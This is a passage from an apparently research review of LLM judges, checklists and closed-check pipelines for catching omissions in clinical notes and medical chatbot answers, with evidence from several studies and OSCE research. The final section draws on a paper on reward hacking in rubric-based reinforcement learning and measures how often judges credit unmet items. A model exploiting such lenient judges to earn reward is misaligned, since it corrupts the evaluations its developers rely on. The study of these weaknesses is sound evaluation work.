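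The team also reworded the prompt for the judge from Composo's product. The original prompt said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that statement lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions. The team doesn't count even the improved result as usable detection because it allows at most 10% false alarms, a limit that reflects a judgement about what a clinic would tolerate.

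Automated prompt optimisation looked much better in development than in the final test. The team used GEPA, in which one model reads descriptions of a prompt's mistakes and rewrites the prompt, and the search keeps versions that score better. In the main campaign, the optimiser learned from 45 consultations and selected prompts on another 20, and the team kept 47 more for the final test.

On the 20 selection consultations, the best new prompt for a holistic judge raised paired discrimination on omissions by 7.3 points. On the held-out consultations, the gain was only 0.4 points, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the old prompt. A new prompt for closed checks gained 5.2 points during selection but did 2.3 points worse than the original on the held-out consultations.

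### Separating the list from the checks

In the closed-check pipeline, a model first reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. The judge then receives the note and the list, and marks each fact as present or absent. A longer version adds an audit between these steps, which removes unsuitable facts and gives each remaining one a severity grade. This version also rechecks any fact the judge marks absent.

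This method could work because the judge has a list of facts to look for, or because it must give a separate verdict on each one. To distinguish the two explanations, the team gave a holistic judge the fact list but still asked for a single score. The table shows paired discrimination on the 131 omission pairs from the held-out consultations.

| Design | Omissions |
|---|---|
| Holistic judge | 0.570 |
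| Holistic judge with the fact list | 0.634 |
| Closed check of each fact | 0.786 |

The list accounts for 0.064 of the total gain of 0.216, or about 30%, and the separate verdicts apparently account for the rest. This split is approximate because the version with the list ran only once, the plain judge varied between 0.508 and 0.603 over three runs, and the two lists were similar but not identical.

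This result complicates Chen and colleagues' explanation that a reviewer can question only what it can name. Their reviewers of answer keys had no source document to suggest what might be missing. In the clinical experiment, the holistic judge had the transcript and a list of named facts, yet it improved only modestly and used just four different scores across 198 notes. Naming the missing fact seems necessary, but the judge also has to give a definite answer about that fact.

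Giving each item its own verdict doesn't help if the checklist is poor. On the full set of 495 pairs, one judge wrote a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript and answered each one. It scored 0.647 on omissions, barely above the 0.634 that the best holistic design scored on the same pairs. Another method, modelled on the open-source evaluation library RAGAS, extracted about 62 facts and checked each against the note. Its coverage score on the full set was 0.817.

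Both methods check their items one by one, so the difference probably comes from the lists. A list of 25 items may leave out the deleted fact, or combine it with others in an item that the note still seems to meet. Fox and colleagues don't report how often either happened. But more items don't always help. On the held-out pairs, the 62-fact method scored 0.801, within the range of the pipeline's three runs with about 39 facts (0.771 to 0.801).

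Splitting the judgement into general qualities did not help either. G-Eval, a judge that scores several named dimensions by asking an open question about each, reached 0.568 on the full set. This fits the earlier distinction between items that name an element and items that only appear specific.

### What extra reasoning adds

A pipeline that gives dozens of verdicts uses more computation than a judge that gives one score, so its advantage could come from the extra computation rather than from how it divides the task. The team tested this on the held-out pairs by letting the holistic judge reason before answering, with the prompt unchanged.

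Extended reasoning did raise the holistic judge's score on omissions, from 0.570 to 0.641 at a medium setting and 0.670 at a high one. The high setting closed almost half the gap to the pipeline's 0.786, although the pipeline's judge used no extended reasoning. With both high reasoning and the fact list, the holistic judge reached 0.699, at about three times the cost of the pipeline's checking stage.

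The benefit depended heavily on the prompt. It was only 0.013 with the team's detailed handwritten prompt, which included eight worked examples. Reasoning also improved the judges' performance on commission errors, so it didn't close the gap between the two types of error. The size of the improvement on commission errors is uncertain because the held-out set had only 20 commission pairs.

### Why an average hides an omission

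A pipeline can check every fact correctly and still fail to flag a note that omits one, because pipelines usually average the verdicts into a coverage score. With 38 equally weighted facts, one omission lowers the score by only 1/38, or about 0.026.

The measured difference was close to that, with average coverage of 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. Complete notes score below 1 because the judge marks some facts absent in them too, sometimes wrongly and sometimes because the note does lack something in the transcript. These small variations can be as large as the effect of a dangerous omission, so no threshold separates the two groups well.

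The 62-fact method normally flags a note if any fact is not fully covered. No real note contains all 62 facts, so this rule flagged 98.7% of the complete notes and 99.0% of those with omissions. With a calibrated threshold on its score instead, the method detected 20.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues got a better result from a rule between these extremes, which flags a note if any critical fact is absent. On the held-out notes, this rule caught 27 of the 131 omissions (20.6%), with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same verdicts, with the threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate, caught only 7.6%. The judge had marked many of the missing facts as absent, but those verdicts often changed the average too little to flag the note.

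On the full set, the rule caught 72 of 293 omissions (24.6%) and flagged 3 of the 112 complete notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. The team devised the rule after seeing the held-out verdicts, so the 20.6% figure is less independent than it looks. But the rule also caught the omission in 27.8% of the 162 pairs from other consultations, so it does not seem to depend on the notes that inspired it.

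The rule does depend on the severity grades. When the team extended it to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7%, because good notes often leave such facts out. Fox also regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the original rule. Without seeing the model's grades, he called only one critical. After seeing the model's reasoning, he raised this to six, and he considered all ten clinically material. The rule therefore seems to flag facts worth recording, but "critical" may overstate their importance.

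The same problem affects any checklist that reports the share of items met. Adding items can improve coverage, but each omission then changes the score less and is easier to overlook. Treating certain items as essential avoids this, if someone can identify those items reliably.

The pipeline has a serious weakness in detecting commission errors. On these errors, its coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on the full set, worse than all eight holistic designs. Adding an invented statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so coverage stays the same. A clinic using the pipeline would need another judge to catch false statements.

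### A single prompt that lists and checks

GEPA's first campaign had produced a prompt that attempts the whole procedure in one call. It tells the judge to mentally list the important facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contains them. None of the starting prompts included this step. Without extended reasoning, the prompt was of little use because its detection rate on the full set (23.0%) was barely higher than its false alarm rate (21.9%). With high reasoning, it became the study's most sensitive usable detector.

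The table compares this evolved prompt with the pipeline under the critical-fact rule, both on the full set.

| | Pipeline with critical-fact rule | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, commission errors | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
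| Reason for a flag | A named critical fact | A score below 10 |

The costs are closer than they look. The evolved prompt's detection figures come from a majority vote of three runs, but its price covers only one. Single runs caught slightly more omissions (38.6% to 41.0%) but had false-alarm rates of up to 9.8%. The pipeline's cost falls to about $0.14 when several notes share a transcript, because it can reuse the fact list.

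A doctor would probably find the pipeline's flags more useful, since each names the missing fact. The evolved prompt also includes an instruction to list omissions, but the team's results use only its score. Detection with that score also depends heavily on the threshold. Flagging every note below a perfect 10 works because over 90% of the complete notes get a 10. Lowering the threshold by one point reduces detection to 14.3%.

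The evolved prompt is weak evidence that listing facts is what helps, although Fox and colleagues consider it important that the optimiser independently produced the same procedure they had designed. On the held-out pairs, the evolved prompt scored 0.669 on omissions, and the plain completeness prompt with the same reasoning budget scored 0.670. The team did not test whether the plain prompt would also support a usable threshold, so reasoning alone might explain much of the result. The comparison between the fact list and the closed checks is stronger evidence.

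Even at the better detection rate, almost two thirds of the omissions go uncaught, though people may not do much better. Fox and colleagues did not test people for comparison. In the planted-error study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions. In another study that the team cites, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4%. These tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly.

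### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method worked on restatement traces, where the main statement of a fact is removed but another remains. The critical-fact rule caught none of the 57, and the evolved prompt caught four (7.0%), about its normal false-alarm rate. The best holistic design also performed at chance, scoring 0.526.

Arguably, the judges were right and the notes were fine. In the shorter version of the pipeline, the instructions tell the judge to accept a fact that appears in an unexpected section. If the plan still mentions the penicillin allergy, "present" is the correct answer to "Does the note record the allergy?"

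Fox and colleagues reply that the location matters. In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs in the whole collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. A doctor who checks only the allergy section could miss an allergy that appears in the plan. But 37 of the surviving statements were in the assessment and plan, where someone reading the whole note would probably see them. These cases are less serious than complete removals, and including them lowers the overall detection rates.

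If location matters, the item should name the section. "Does the allergy section record the penicillin allergy?" is still a closed check, but the statement in the plan would no longer satisfy it. The team suggests scoring each section separately, which would have a similar effect, but has not tested this.

### Is the test circular?

The pipeline works much like the process that built the benchmark. In both, a model lists the facts in a transcript and then looks for them in a note, and the same model wrote both sets of lists. The pipeline might therefore do well because it tends to list the same facts that the team chose to delete.

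The 62-fact method provides the best reply to this objection. It extracts facts with different prompts and a different model, yet it matched the pipeline on the held-out pairs, so the result is unlikely to depend on shared prompts or a shared model. A broader version of the objection remains unanswered, because the 62-fact method also takes its facts from the transcript, as does every omission in the benchmark. The test doesn't cover advice that the doctor should have given but didn't, such as the warning about ibuprofen. The results show that closed checks help when a source contains the missing fact, which is the easiest case for writing a list.

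Fox and colleagues also cite DeLucia and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, which found that holistic judges were poor at assessing completeness. That study supports the result for holistic judges but did not test the pipeline. More relevant to the pipeline is that the model's lists recovered 646 of 650 human-written facts. This suggests that the lists include what people would include, although the team wrote those consultations too.

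The last reply is a test in which Fox reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best holistic judge had disagreed. He did not know which judge had given which verdict or whether a note had been edited, and he agreed with the pipeline all ten times. In six of the ten, the pipeline had named the fact that the team had deleted, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. For those six, his verdict confirms that the fact was absent, which the team already knew because it had deleted the fact. In two others, the holistic judge may have been reacting to a flaw that the question to Fox did not cover. The test is good evidence that the pipeline's individual verdicts are accurate, but it doesn't show that the deleted facts are a fair sample of what doctors would call omissions.

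### Notes from commercial scribes

The team also ran three of the judges on unaltered notes from the companion study, which had collected 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The test used all 87 notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission and 174 in which the search had found no errors. Each judge kept the rule it had used on the benchmark.

| Judge | Flagged, verified omission | Flagged, no error found |
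|---|---|---|
| Best holistic design | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline with critical-fact rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three judges detected more than they had on the benchmark, but their false-alarm rates also rose, about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the evolved prompt. A clinic that relied on the benchmark rates of 2.7% or 6.2% would have expected far too few false alarms. With a lower threshold, the evolved prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The team chose that threshold using the same notes, so it might not work as well on new ones. They did not recalibrate the pipeline.

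The pipeline did better at explaining omissions than at avoiding false alarms. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and for 34 of them it named a fact that matched the panel's finding. Matching is based on shared words, and a stricter setting lowers the match rate from about 76% to 58%. This is still a better answer to the circularity objection than the tests on planted omissions, because the scribes left these facts out on their own.

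The higher false-alarm rates partly reflect less complete notes. The pipeline checked about as many facts per note as it did on the benchmark, but marked an average of 2.0 absent, up from 1.1. Some of these facts may be real omissions that the panel missed, while others may be details that doctors would leave out too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives an example of the second kind. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions, and the researchers compared them with notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item, which the researchers took as a sign that it wasn't very important. Nobody outside Fox and colleagues' group has checked how many of the flags in their study are details that doctors would also leave out.

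## Comparisons with human judgement

Most studies of checklist grading compare checklist scores with ratings people have already given the same answers, rather than testing the checklist on answers with deliberate omissions. A grader that ranks answers very differently from people is hard to trust, but agreement doesn't show that the grader catches omissions, since the raters may have missed them too.

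The usual measure is a correlation between the two sets of scores. Spearman's ρ, for example, compares how people and the judge rank the same answers. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of answers and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of answer *i*. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose people rank five answers to the warfarin question and put the only one that warns about ibuprofen first. A judge that overlooks the warning puts that answer second and otherwise agrees. Then Σ*d*ᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, well above any correlation in the tables below, although the judge missed the most important difference between the answers.

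### CheckEval and human ratings

Lee and colleagues tested CheckEval, their shared-list method, with 12 judge models, from small open models to GPT-4 Turbo. They used two datasets with human ratings. SummEval has 1,600 news summaries rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Topical-Chat has chatbot replies rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. Each judge also graded the texts with G-Eval, which gives one score for each quality, and with SEEval, which adds a short justification before the score.

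The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings for three of the judges, and the average for all 12.

| Judge | SummEval, G-Eval | SummEval, CheckEval | Topical-Chat, G-Eval | Topical-Chat, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Average of 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

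CheckEval beat G-Eval for all 12 judges on SummEval and for 10 of them on Topical-Chat. SEEval averaged 0.41 on SummEval, so asking for a justification helped much less than using a checklist. The checklist seems mainly to bring weak judges closer to the level of good ones. The gains were largest for judges that did badly with G-Eval, while Mistral-Large and GPT-4 Turbo, which already did well, improved by 0.03 or less on SummEval.

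An average over four qualities also hides which of them improved. In SummEval, relevance is the quality closest to omissions, because it measures whether the summary selects the article's important content. The next table shows the published SummEval figures for each quality, averaged over the 12 judges. It also shows how well the judges agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

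| Quality | Correlation with people, G-Eval | Correlation with people, CheckEval | Agreement between judges, G-Eval | Agreement between judges, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

The checklist helped most with coherence and fluency and did not help with relevance. Nine of the 12 judges agreed slightly less with the human relevance ratings when using the checklist than when using G-Eval. This is to be expected, because a checklist shared across articles can't include the main points of each one.

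CheckEval also had trouble with some poor texts. When Lee and colleagues split the data by human rating, it clearly outperformed G-Eval on good texts (0.34 against 0.16 for fluency in SummEval). But it often gave uniformly low scores to poorly grounded chatbot replies, because a strict "no" doesn't show how bad a reply is.

The researchers also tried giving the items different weights, fitted to the human ratings for a fifth of the SummEval data, but only two of the 12 judges improved. This result is weak evidence about the expert weights in a rubric like HealthBench's, because fitted weights are larger for items that predict how people usually score. An item about a rare but dangerous omission may hardly affect the fit.

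### Agreement between judges

Lee and colleagues care as much about agreement between judge models as about correlation with human judgement. If two models of similar ability score the same summary differently, the result depends on which one the researcher chose. They report that CheckEval raised average agreement between models by 0.45.

That figure appears to be the gain in Krippendorff's alpha over G-Eval, averaged over six overlapping groups of judges and both datasets. For all 12 judges together, alpha rose by 0.39 on each dataset. The gain depends on the statistic, and with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, the average over the same groups is about 0.23. Some of the improvement could come from asking for yes/no answers instead of scores on a scale. The CheckEval paper tested this by converting G-Eval's SummEval scores to yes/no verdicts, which raised kappa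 for all 12 judges from 0.19 to 0.28. CheckEval reached 0.48, so the format explains only part of the difference.

Higher agreement between judges makes scores more reproducible, but it doesn't make them accurate. For relevance, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.08 to 0.76, while their correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.45. Judges can agree because they all miss the same omission. All 12 answered the same questions, which people had drafted and GPT-4o had expanded. If those questions didn't cover an important fact, no judge would penalize a summary for leaving it out.

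Lee and colleagues also had three people fill in the relevance checklist for 100 summaries. Kappa was 0.53 among the people and 0.49 when the researchers added the three large open models as raters. Among those three models alone, it was 0.88 across all of SummEval. If they agreed about as well on the 100 summaries, kappa between a person and a model must have been only around 0.35, which would mean the models agreed with one another much more than with the people.

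In a smaller test, three people completed the full checklist for 20 summaries. Their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings, so even when people answer the questions, the checklist measures something a little different from an overall impression. The three large models' scores correlated at 0.72 or 0.73 with the human checklist scores. These figures are rough because the test covered only 20 summaries.

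Shared material can produce agreement between judges. In *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025), several judges read an analysis by GPT-4o before they scored an answer. Qwen2-72B's agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61.4% to 74.0%, but its agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not seen the analysis, rose only from 62.3% to 62.9%. Smaller judges also moved closer to Claude, so the analysis did help them somewhat.

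*RocketEval* reports a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences for a very small judge, Gemma-2-2B, using checklists. The correlation is between rankings of whole models, each based on scores for many answers, so mistakes on single answers can cancel out. Individual comparisons are much noisier. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, people agree with one another 64.8% of the time about which of two answers is better or whether they tie, and GPT-4o agrees with people 66.7% of the time. A judge could therefore rank models almost perfectly and still be unreliable at detecting a missing warning in a particular answer.

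### When a checklist helps

Lee and colleagues gave every text a checklist. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, asked whether a judge needs one every time. GPT-4o wrote checklists for each question in six ways:

- from a baseline prompt that asks for precise yes/no items
- from the same prompt with an instruction to consider what a good answer might contain
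- with half as many items as the baseline
- with one and a half times as many
- by revising the baseline list after criticising it
- from the prompt used in TICK

Eight judge models, ranging from about 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, then used the lists. They chose the better answer in each pair from LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs designed to mislead judges. They also scored 250 answers from InFoBench, a test of instruction following, on a scale from 1 to 5.

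For selective use, the judge first graded each case ten times without a checklist. For pairs, it compared the answers five times in each order. If the votes were split enough, it graded the case again with the checklist; otherwise, the first result stood. Across the 48 combinations of six kinds of checklist and eight judges, selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 for pairs and in none for direct scores.

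The 20 successes came from only four judges. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with all six kinds of checklist, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges didn't improve significantly with any. There is no obvious pattern by model size, and no kind of checklist was consistently best. For six of the eight judges, though, accuracy on pairs was worst with no checklist.

The lack of any effect on direct scores may be due as much to the human ratings as to the checklists. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the LLMBar pairs. The experts who scored InFoBench agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.353 on the easy questions and 0.519 on the hard ones. With ratings this noisy and only 250 answers, a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

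Selective use can save work, but it is poorly suited to catching omissions because it assumes that a judge in need of help will give inconsistent verdicts. A judge that overlooks the ibuprofen warning can prefer the incomplete warfarin answer every time. Its votes would look reliable, so it would never use the checklist that includes the missing warning.

### Valid items that lower agreement

Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at which items brought a judge closer to the human ratings. They removed one item at a time and measured the change:

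Δ = |*h* − *s*| − |*h* − *s*₋ᵢ|

Here *h* is the average human score, *s* is the judge's average score with the full checklist, and *s*₋ᵢ is its average score without item *i*. If Δ is positive, removing the item brings the judge's score closer to the human score, so the researchers call the item negative. They calculated Δ only for Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest judge, and only for checklists that had clearly helped or harmed its agreement with people.

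About 40% of the items in the harmful checklists were negative on both datasets, but most of these had little effect. The researchers read 204 of the negative items with the largest effects and judged 177 (86.8%) to be reasonable requirements for the question. About three quarters of these 177 overlapped with requirements that people had written.

This is odd only if the human ratings are a perfect standard. A person giving an overall score may not check every requirement, or may notice a failure and decide it doesn't matter. Suppose the raters overlook the missing ibuprofen warning and give the warfarin answer 5 out of 5. A judge with the full checklist notices the omission and gives it 3, but without the ibuprofen item it also gives 5. The judge's score then differs from the human score by 2 with the item and by 0 without it, so Δ is 2 − 0 = 2, and the most useful item on the list is counted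 as the most harmful.

Raters can overlook omissions, as physicians did with most of those planted in AI-drafted messages. Selecting checklist items by their correlation with human ratings therefore risks deleting the ones that catch what people miss. Furuhashi and colleagues don't report how many of their negative items concerned omissions, and a small judge model may have answered some valid items wrongly. Their result is still a good reason to be careful about judging a checklist by its correlation with human ratings, whether that correlation is high or low.

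### Clinicians' judgements of completeness

A fairer test compares the judge with people who were specifically looking for omissions. DeLucia and colleagues did this for medical chatbots, using Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a Llama model with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini as judges.

DeLucia and colleagues' cleaner dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers to 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians recorded what each answer left out and how much harm that could cause. The researchers counted an answer as incomplete if it had at least one omission of moderate severity or worse, and 34% of the answers did.

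The judges used three kinds of rubric: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale based on potential for harm, and a checklist written for each question and scored by the share of items met. For MedExpert, a model wrote the checklists, which averaged six items, after seeing the two most similar HealthBench questions and their criteria. The two scales also had a version with worked examples and an instruction to search actively for omissions.

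DeLucia and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer lower than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. This is similar to the paired discrimination in the previous section, but harder because the two answers usually respond to different questions. The table gives the range across the three judges.

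| Rubric | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Three-point scale with examples | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Five-point harm scale | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Five-point harm scale with examples | 0.49–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Checklist | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 (inflated) |

On MedExpert, none of the judges, including the checklist, did much better than guessing. With GPT-5 Mini, the checklist flagged nearly every answer. Its recall for incomplete answers rounded to 1, but its precision was 0.34, the same as the share of incomplete answers in the dataset. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with any of these judges, a clinic would have to review at least 90% of all answers.

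This seems to contradict the result for clinical notes, where closed checks clearly beat a holistic judge. The main difference is probably how the list was made. The clinical pipeline took its facts from a transcript that contained the missing one, whereas here the model had to generate the requirements from the question and two examples. DeLucia and colleagues' error analysis fits this explanation. In 80.7% of the checklist's false alarms, the judge had flagged something the clinician considered supplementary. The study doesn't show whether the explanation is right, because it never gave the judges a clinician-written checklist for MedExpert.

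In the version of the scales with examples, the judge had to list what a doctor would normally consider, compare the answer with that list, and then decide how serious each omission was. This resembles the evolved prompt that did well on clinical notes, but it made little difference on MedExpert, where the judge had no transcript to draw on.

DeLucia and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that examples only make a judge flag more answers, without helping it tell complete from incomplete ones. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 when examples were added, although GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The models tested are also no longer the best available. GPT-5 Mini dates from August 2025, and the other two are older.

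### Ground truth from a similar judge

The checklist scores on HealthBench, 0.85 to 0.93, are much higher than the others in the table. DeLucia and colleagues exclude them from their main analysis for a reason that also applies to many other tests of judges.

HealthBench includes criteria written by doctors and supplies "ideal" answers for 1,281 of its conversations, but it has no verdicts on those answers. DeLucia and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 check each ideal answer against the doctors' criteria for completeness, and they called an answer complete if it met at least 75% of them. By that standard, 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete.

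The checklist judges then repeated almost the same task, reading the same answers, checking the same criteria and calculating the same share. A high AUC therefore shows mainly that Llama, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini give similar verdicts to GPT-4.1, not that the verdicts are right. If an answer says "be careful with painkillers" and both a judge and GPT-4.1 accept this as a warning about ibuprofen, the test counts their shared mistake as a success.

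The shared list inflates the score in another way. If the doctors left a fact off the list, its absence from an answer doesn't count against the answer in either the ground truth or the checklist judge's verdict, so the score doesn't reflect gaps in the list. A judge with a different rubric might notice the missing fact, and would lose marks for doing so.

Agreement with GPT-4.1 is still more informative than agreement with an arbitrary model, because GPT-4.1's verdicts on single criteria had an F1 of 0.79 against physicians' verdicts in the original HealthBench work. The result also suggests that different models apply an existing list in much the same way. But the other HealthBench figures in the table are also based on GPT-4.1's verdicts, so MedExpert, where clinicians identified the omissions themselves, gives a better estimate of how judges compare with clinicians.

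### The same verdict for different reasons

A correlation counts a judge and a clinician as agreeing when both call an answer incomplete, even if they noticed different omissions. DeLucia and colleagues checked whether the reasons matched in 8,725 such cases across judges and rubrics, excluding the inflated checklist results. The judge identified the clinician's main concern in only 24.6% of them. The reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and did not overlap at all in 30.2%.

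One of the answers was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician criticized it for not saying to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge criticized it for omitting advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Both gave the answer a low score. If a developer had used the judge's comments to improve the answer, the new version would have been longer and still lacked the warning the clinician wanted.

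When a judge passed an answer that the clinician had called incomplete, its explanation did not identify the omission in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric. Adding examples to the prompt led judges to identify more omissions, but also to dismiss them as unimportant more often.

These percentages depend on GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges under test, which compared the explanations and sorted the errors using examples that two of the researchers had labelled. DeLucia and colleagues don't report how often it agreed with people on new cases. The judge in the pregnancy example may also have made a valid point, since one clinician's list of omissions may be incomplete. The exact share of matching reasons is therefore uncertain, but agreement on verdicts was clearly much higher than agreement on what was missing.

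### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical educators have debated for decades whether to grade students with checklists or overall impressions. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move through a series of short stations where they might interview an actor playing a patient or perform a procedure. An examiner marks each performance with a checklist, a global rating of its overall quality, or both. The global rating is much like a holistic judge's verdict, except that the examiner is usually an expert.

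Checklist scores and global ratings can differ a lot. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014) compared them for 144 trainees and found a correlation of only 0.19. Scores on a written knowledge test had a correlation of 0.27 with the global rating and 0.14 with the checklist. Only the first was statistically significant, but with about 140 trainees, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the checklist the weakest part of the assessment because of its poor reliability.

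A more basic criticism is that checklists reward thoroughness over expertise. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made this criticism in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. A student who has learned a routine asks every question on it and gets a mark for each. An experienced doctor may recognise the likely problem early, ask a few well-chosen questions and skip the rest. The skipped questions count as omissions on the checklist, even though the doctor had good reason to skip them. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians in two 15-minute interviews each to see how the experts' style differed.

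Checklist scores and global ratings are hard to compare because an examiner who has just filled in a checklist may base the global rating on it, which would make the two look more alike than they are. *The risks of thoroughness* describes a study that avoided this by assessing 39 students with checklists and another 57 with a single global rating at each of eight stations. However, this design can't show how the two methods would mark the same performance. Research on AI judges has an advantage because a model can grade the same answer twice with no memory of the first attempt.

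Later studies have been more favourable to checklists. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013) tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that both the checklist and the global rating distinguished between levels of expertise. The researchers suggest that their checklist may have done better than earlier ones because it scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found that the two methods performed alike in simulated paediatric emergencies. Agreement between raters was above 0.9 for both, and both scores rose slightly with training. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023) found a positive correlation between the two kinds of score and concluded that no single method is best.

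Checklists have also changed. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, point out that many no longer consist of equal yes/no items. Newer ones focus on key features of the performance or group small steps together, and can give some items more weight. Much of the older criticism doesn't apply to these designs. An expert should get the mark for an item that covers only a question no competent doctor would skip.

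That reply depends on examiners knowing which questions those are. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025) notes that global ratings can be subjective and biased, while checklists come from panels of experts who agree on the critical items. But *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* reports that doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count. A checklist can therefore move the subjective decision from the examiner to whoever writes the list, and that decision then applies to every student.

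Most OSCE researchers want a score that rises with competence, so they see a checklist that penalises an efficient expert as flawed. Someone looking for omissions largely wants to measure thoroughness. If an experienced doctor forgets to ask about allergies, a high global rating may hide the omission, but a failed checklist item records it. The criticism still holds for unnecessary items. An AI answer that leaves out minor advice to make room for the ibuprofen warning would lose marks, as the efficient doctor does. DeLucia and colleagues found that unnecessary requirements caused most of their checklist judge's false alarms.

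## Audits of the verdicts on single items

If an answer leaves out the ibuprofen warning but the judge marks that checklist item as met, the omission goes unnoticed. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing the judge's verdicts with a more trusted set of reference verdicts on the same items. A false positive is an item that the judge marks as met and the reference marks as unmet, and a false negative is the reverse. When an item asks for specific content, a false positive probably means that the judge missed an omission.

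### How often judges credit unmet items

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested seven possible judges on answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub. The reference verdict on each rubric item was the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows four of the seven judges.

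| Judge | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

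The three figures for each subject add up to about 100%, so the false-positive rates are shares of all items. The more relevant rate for omissions is the share of unmet items that the judge marks as met, which is higher. Elsewhere in the paper, the same small model's medical answers earned about 29% of the available rubric weight. If about 71% of the items in the audit were unmet, GPT-5 marked about 6% of those unmet items as met, GPT-4o-mini 15% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 52%. On that estimate, a judge that rejected every item without reading the answer would have agreed with the panel more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

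The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 items per subject, using answers by older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet items. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts' verdicts confirm that GPT-4o-mini is a weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its "errors" in the table may be cases where the panel was wrong.

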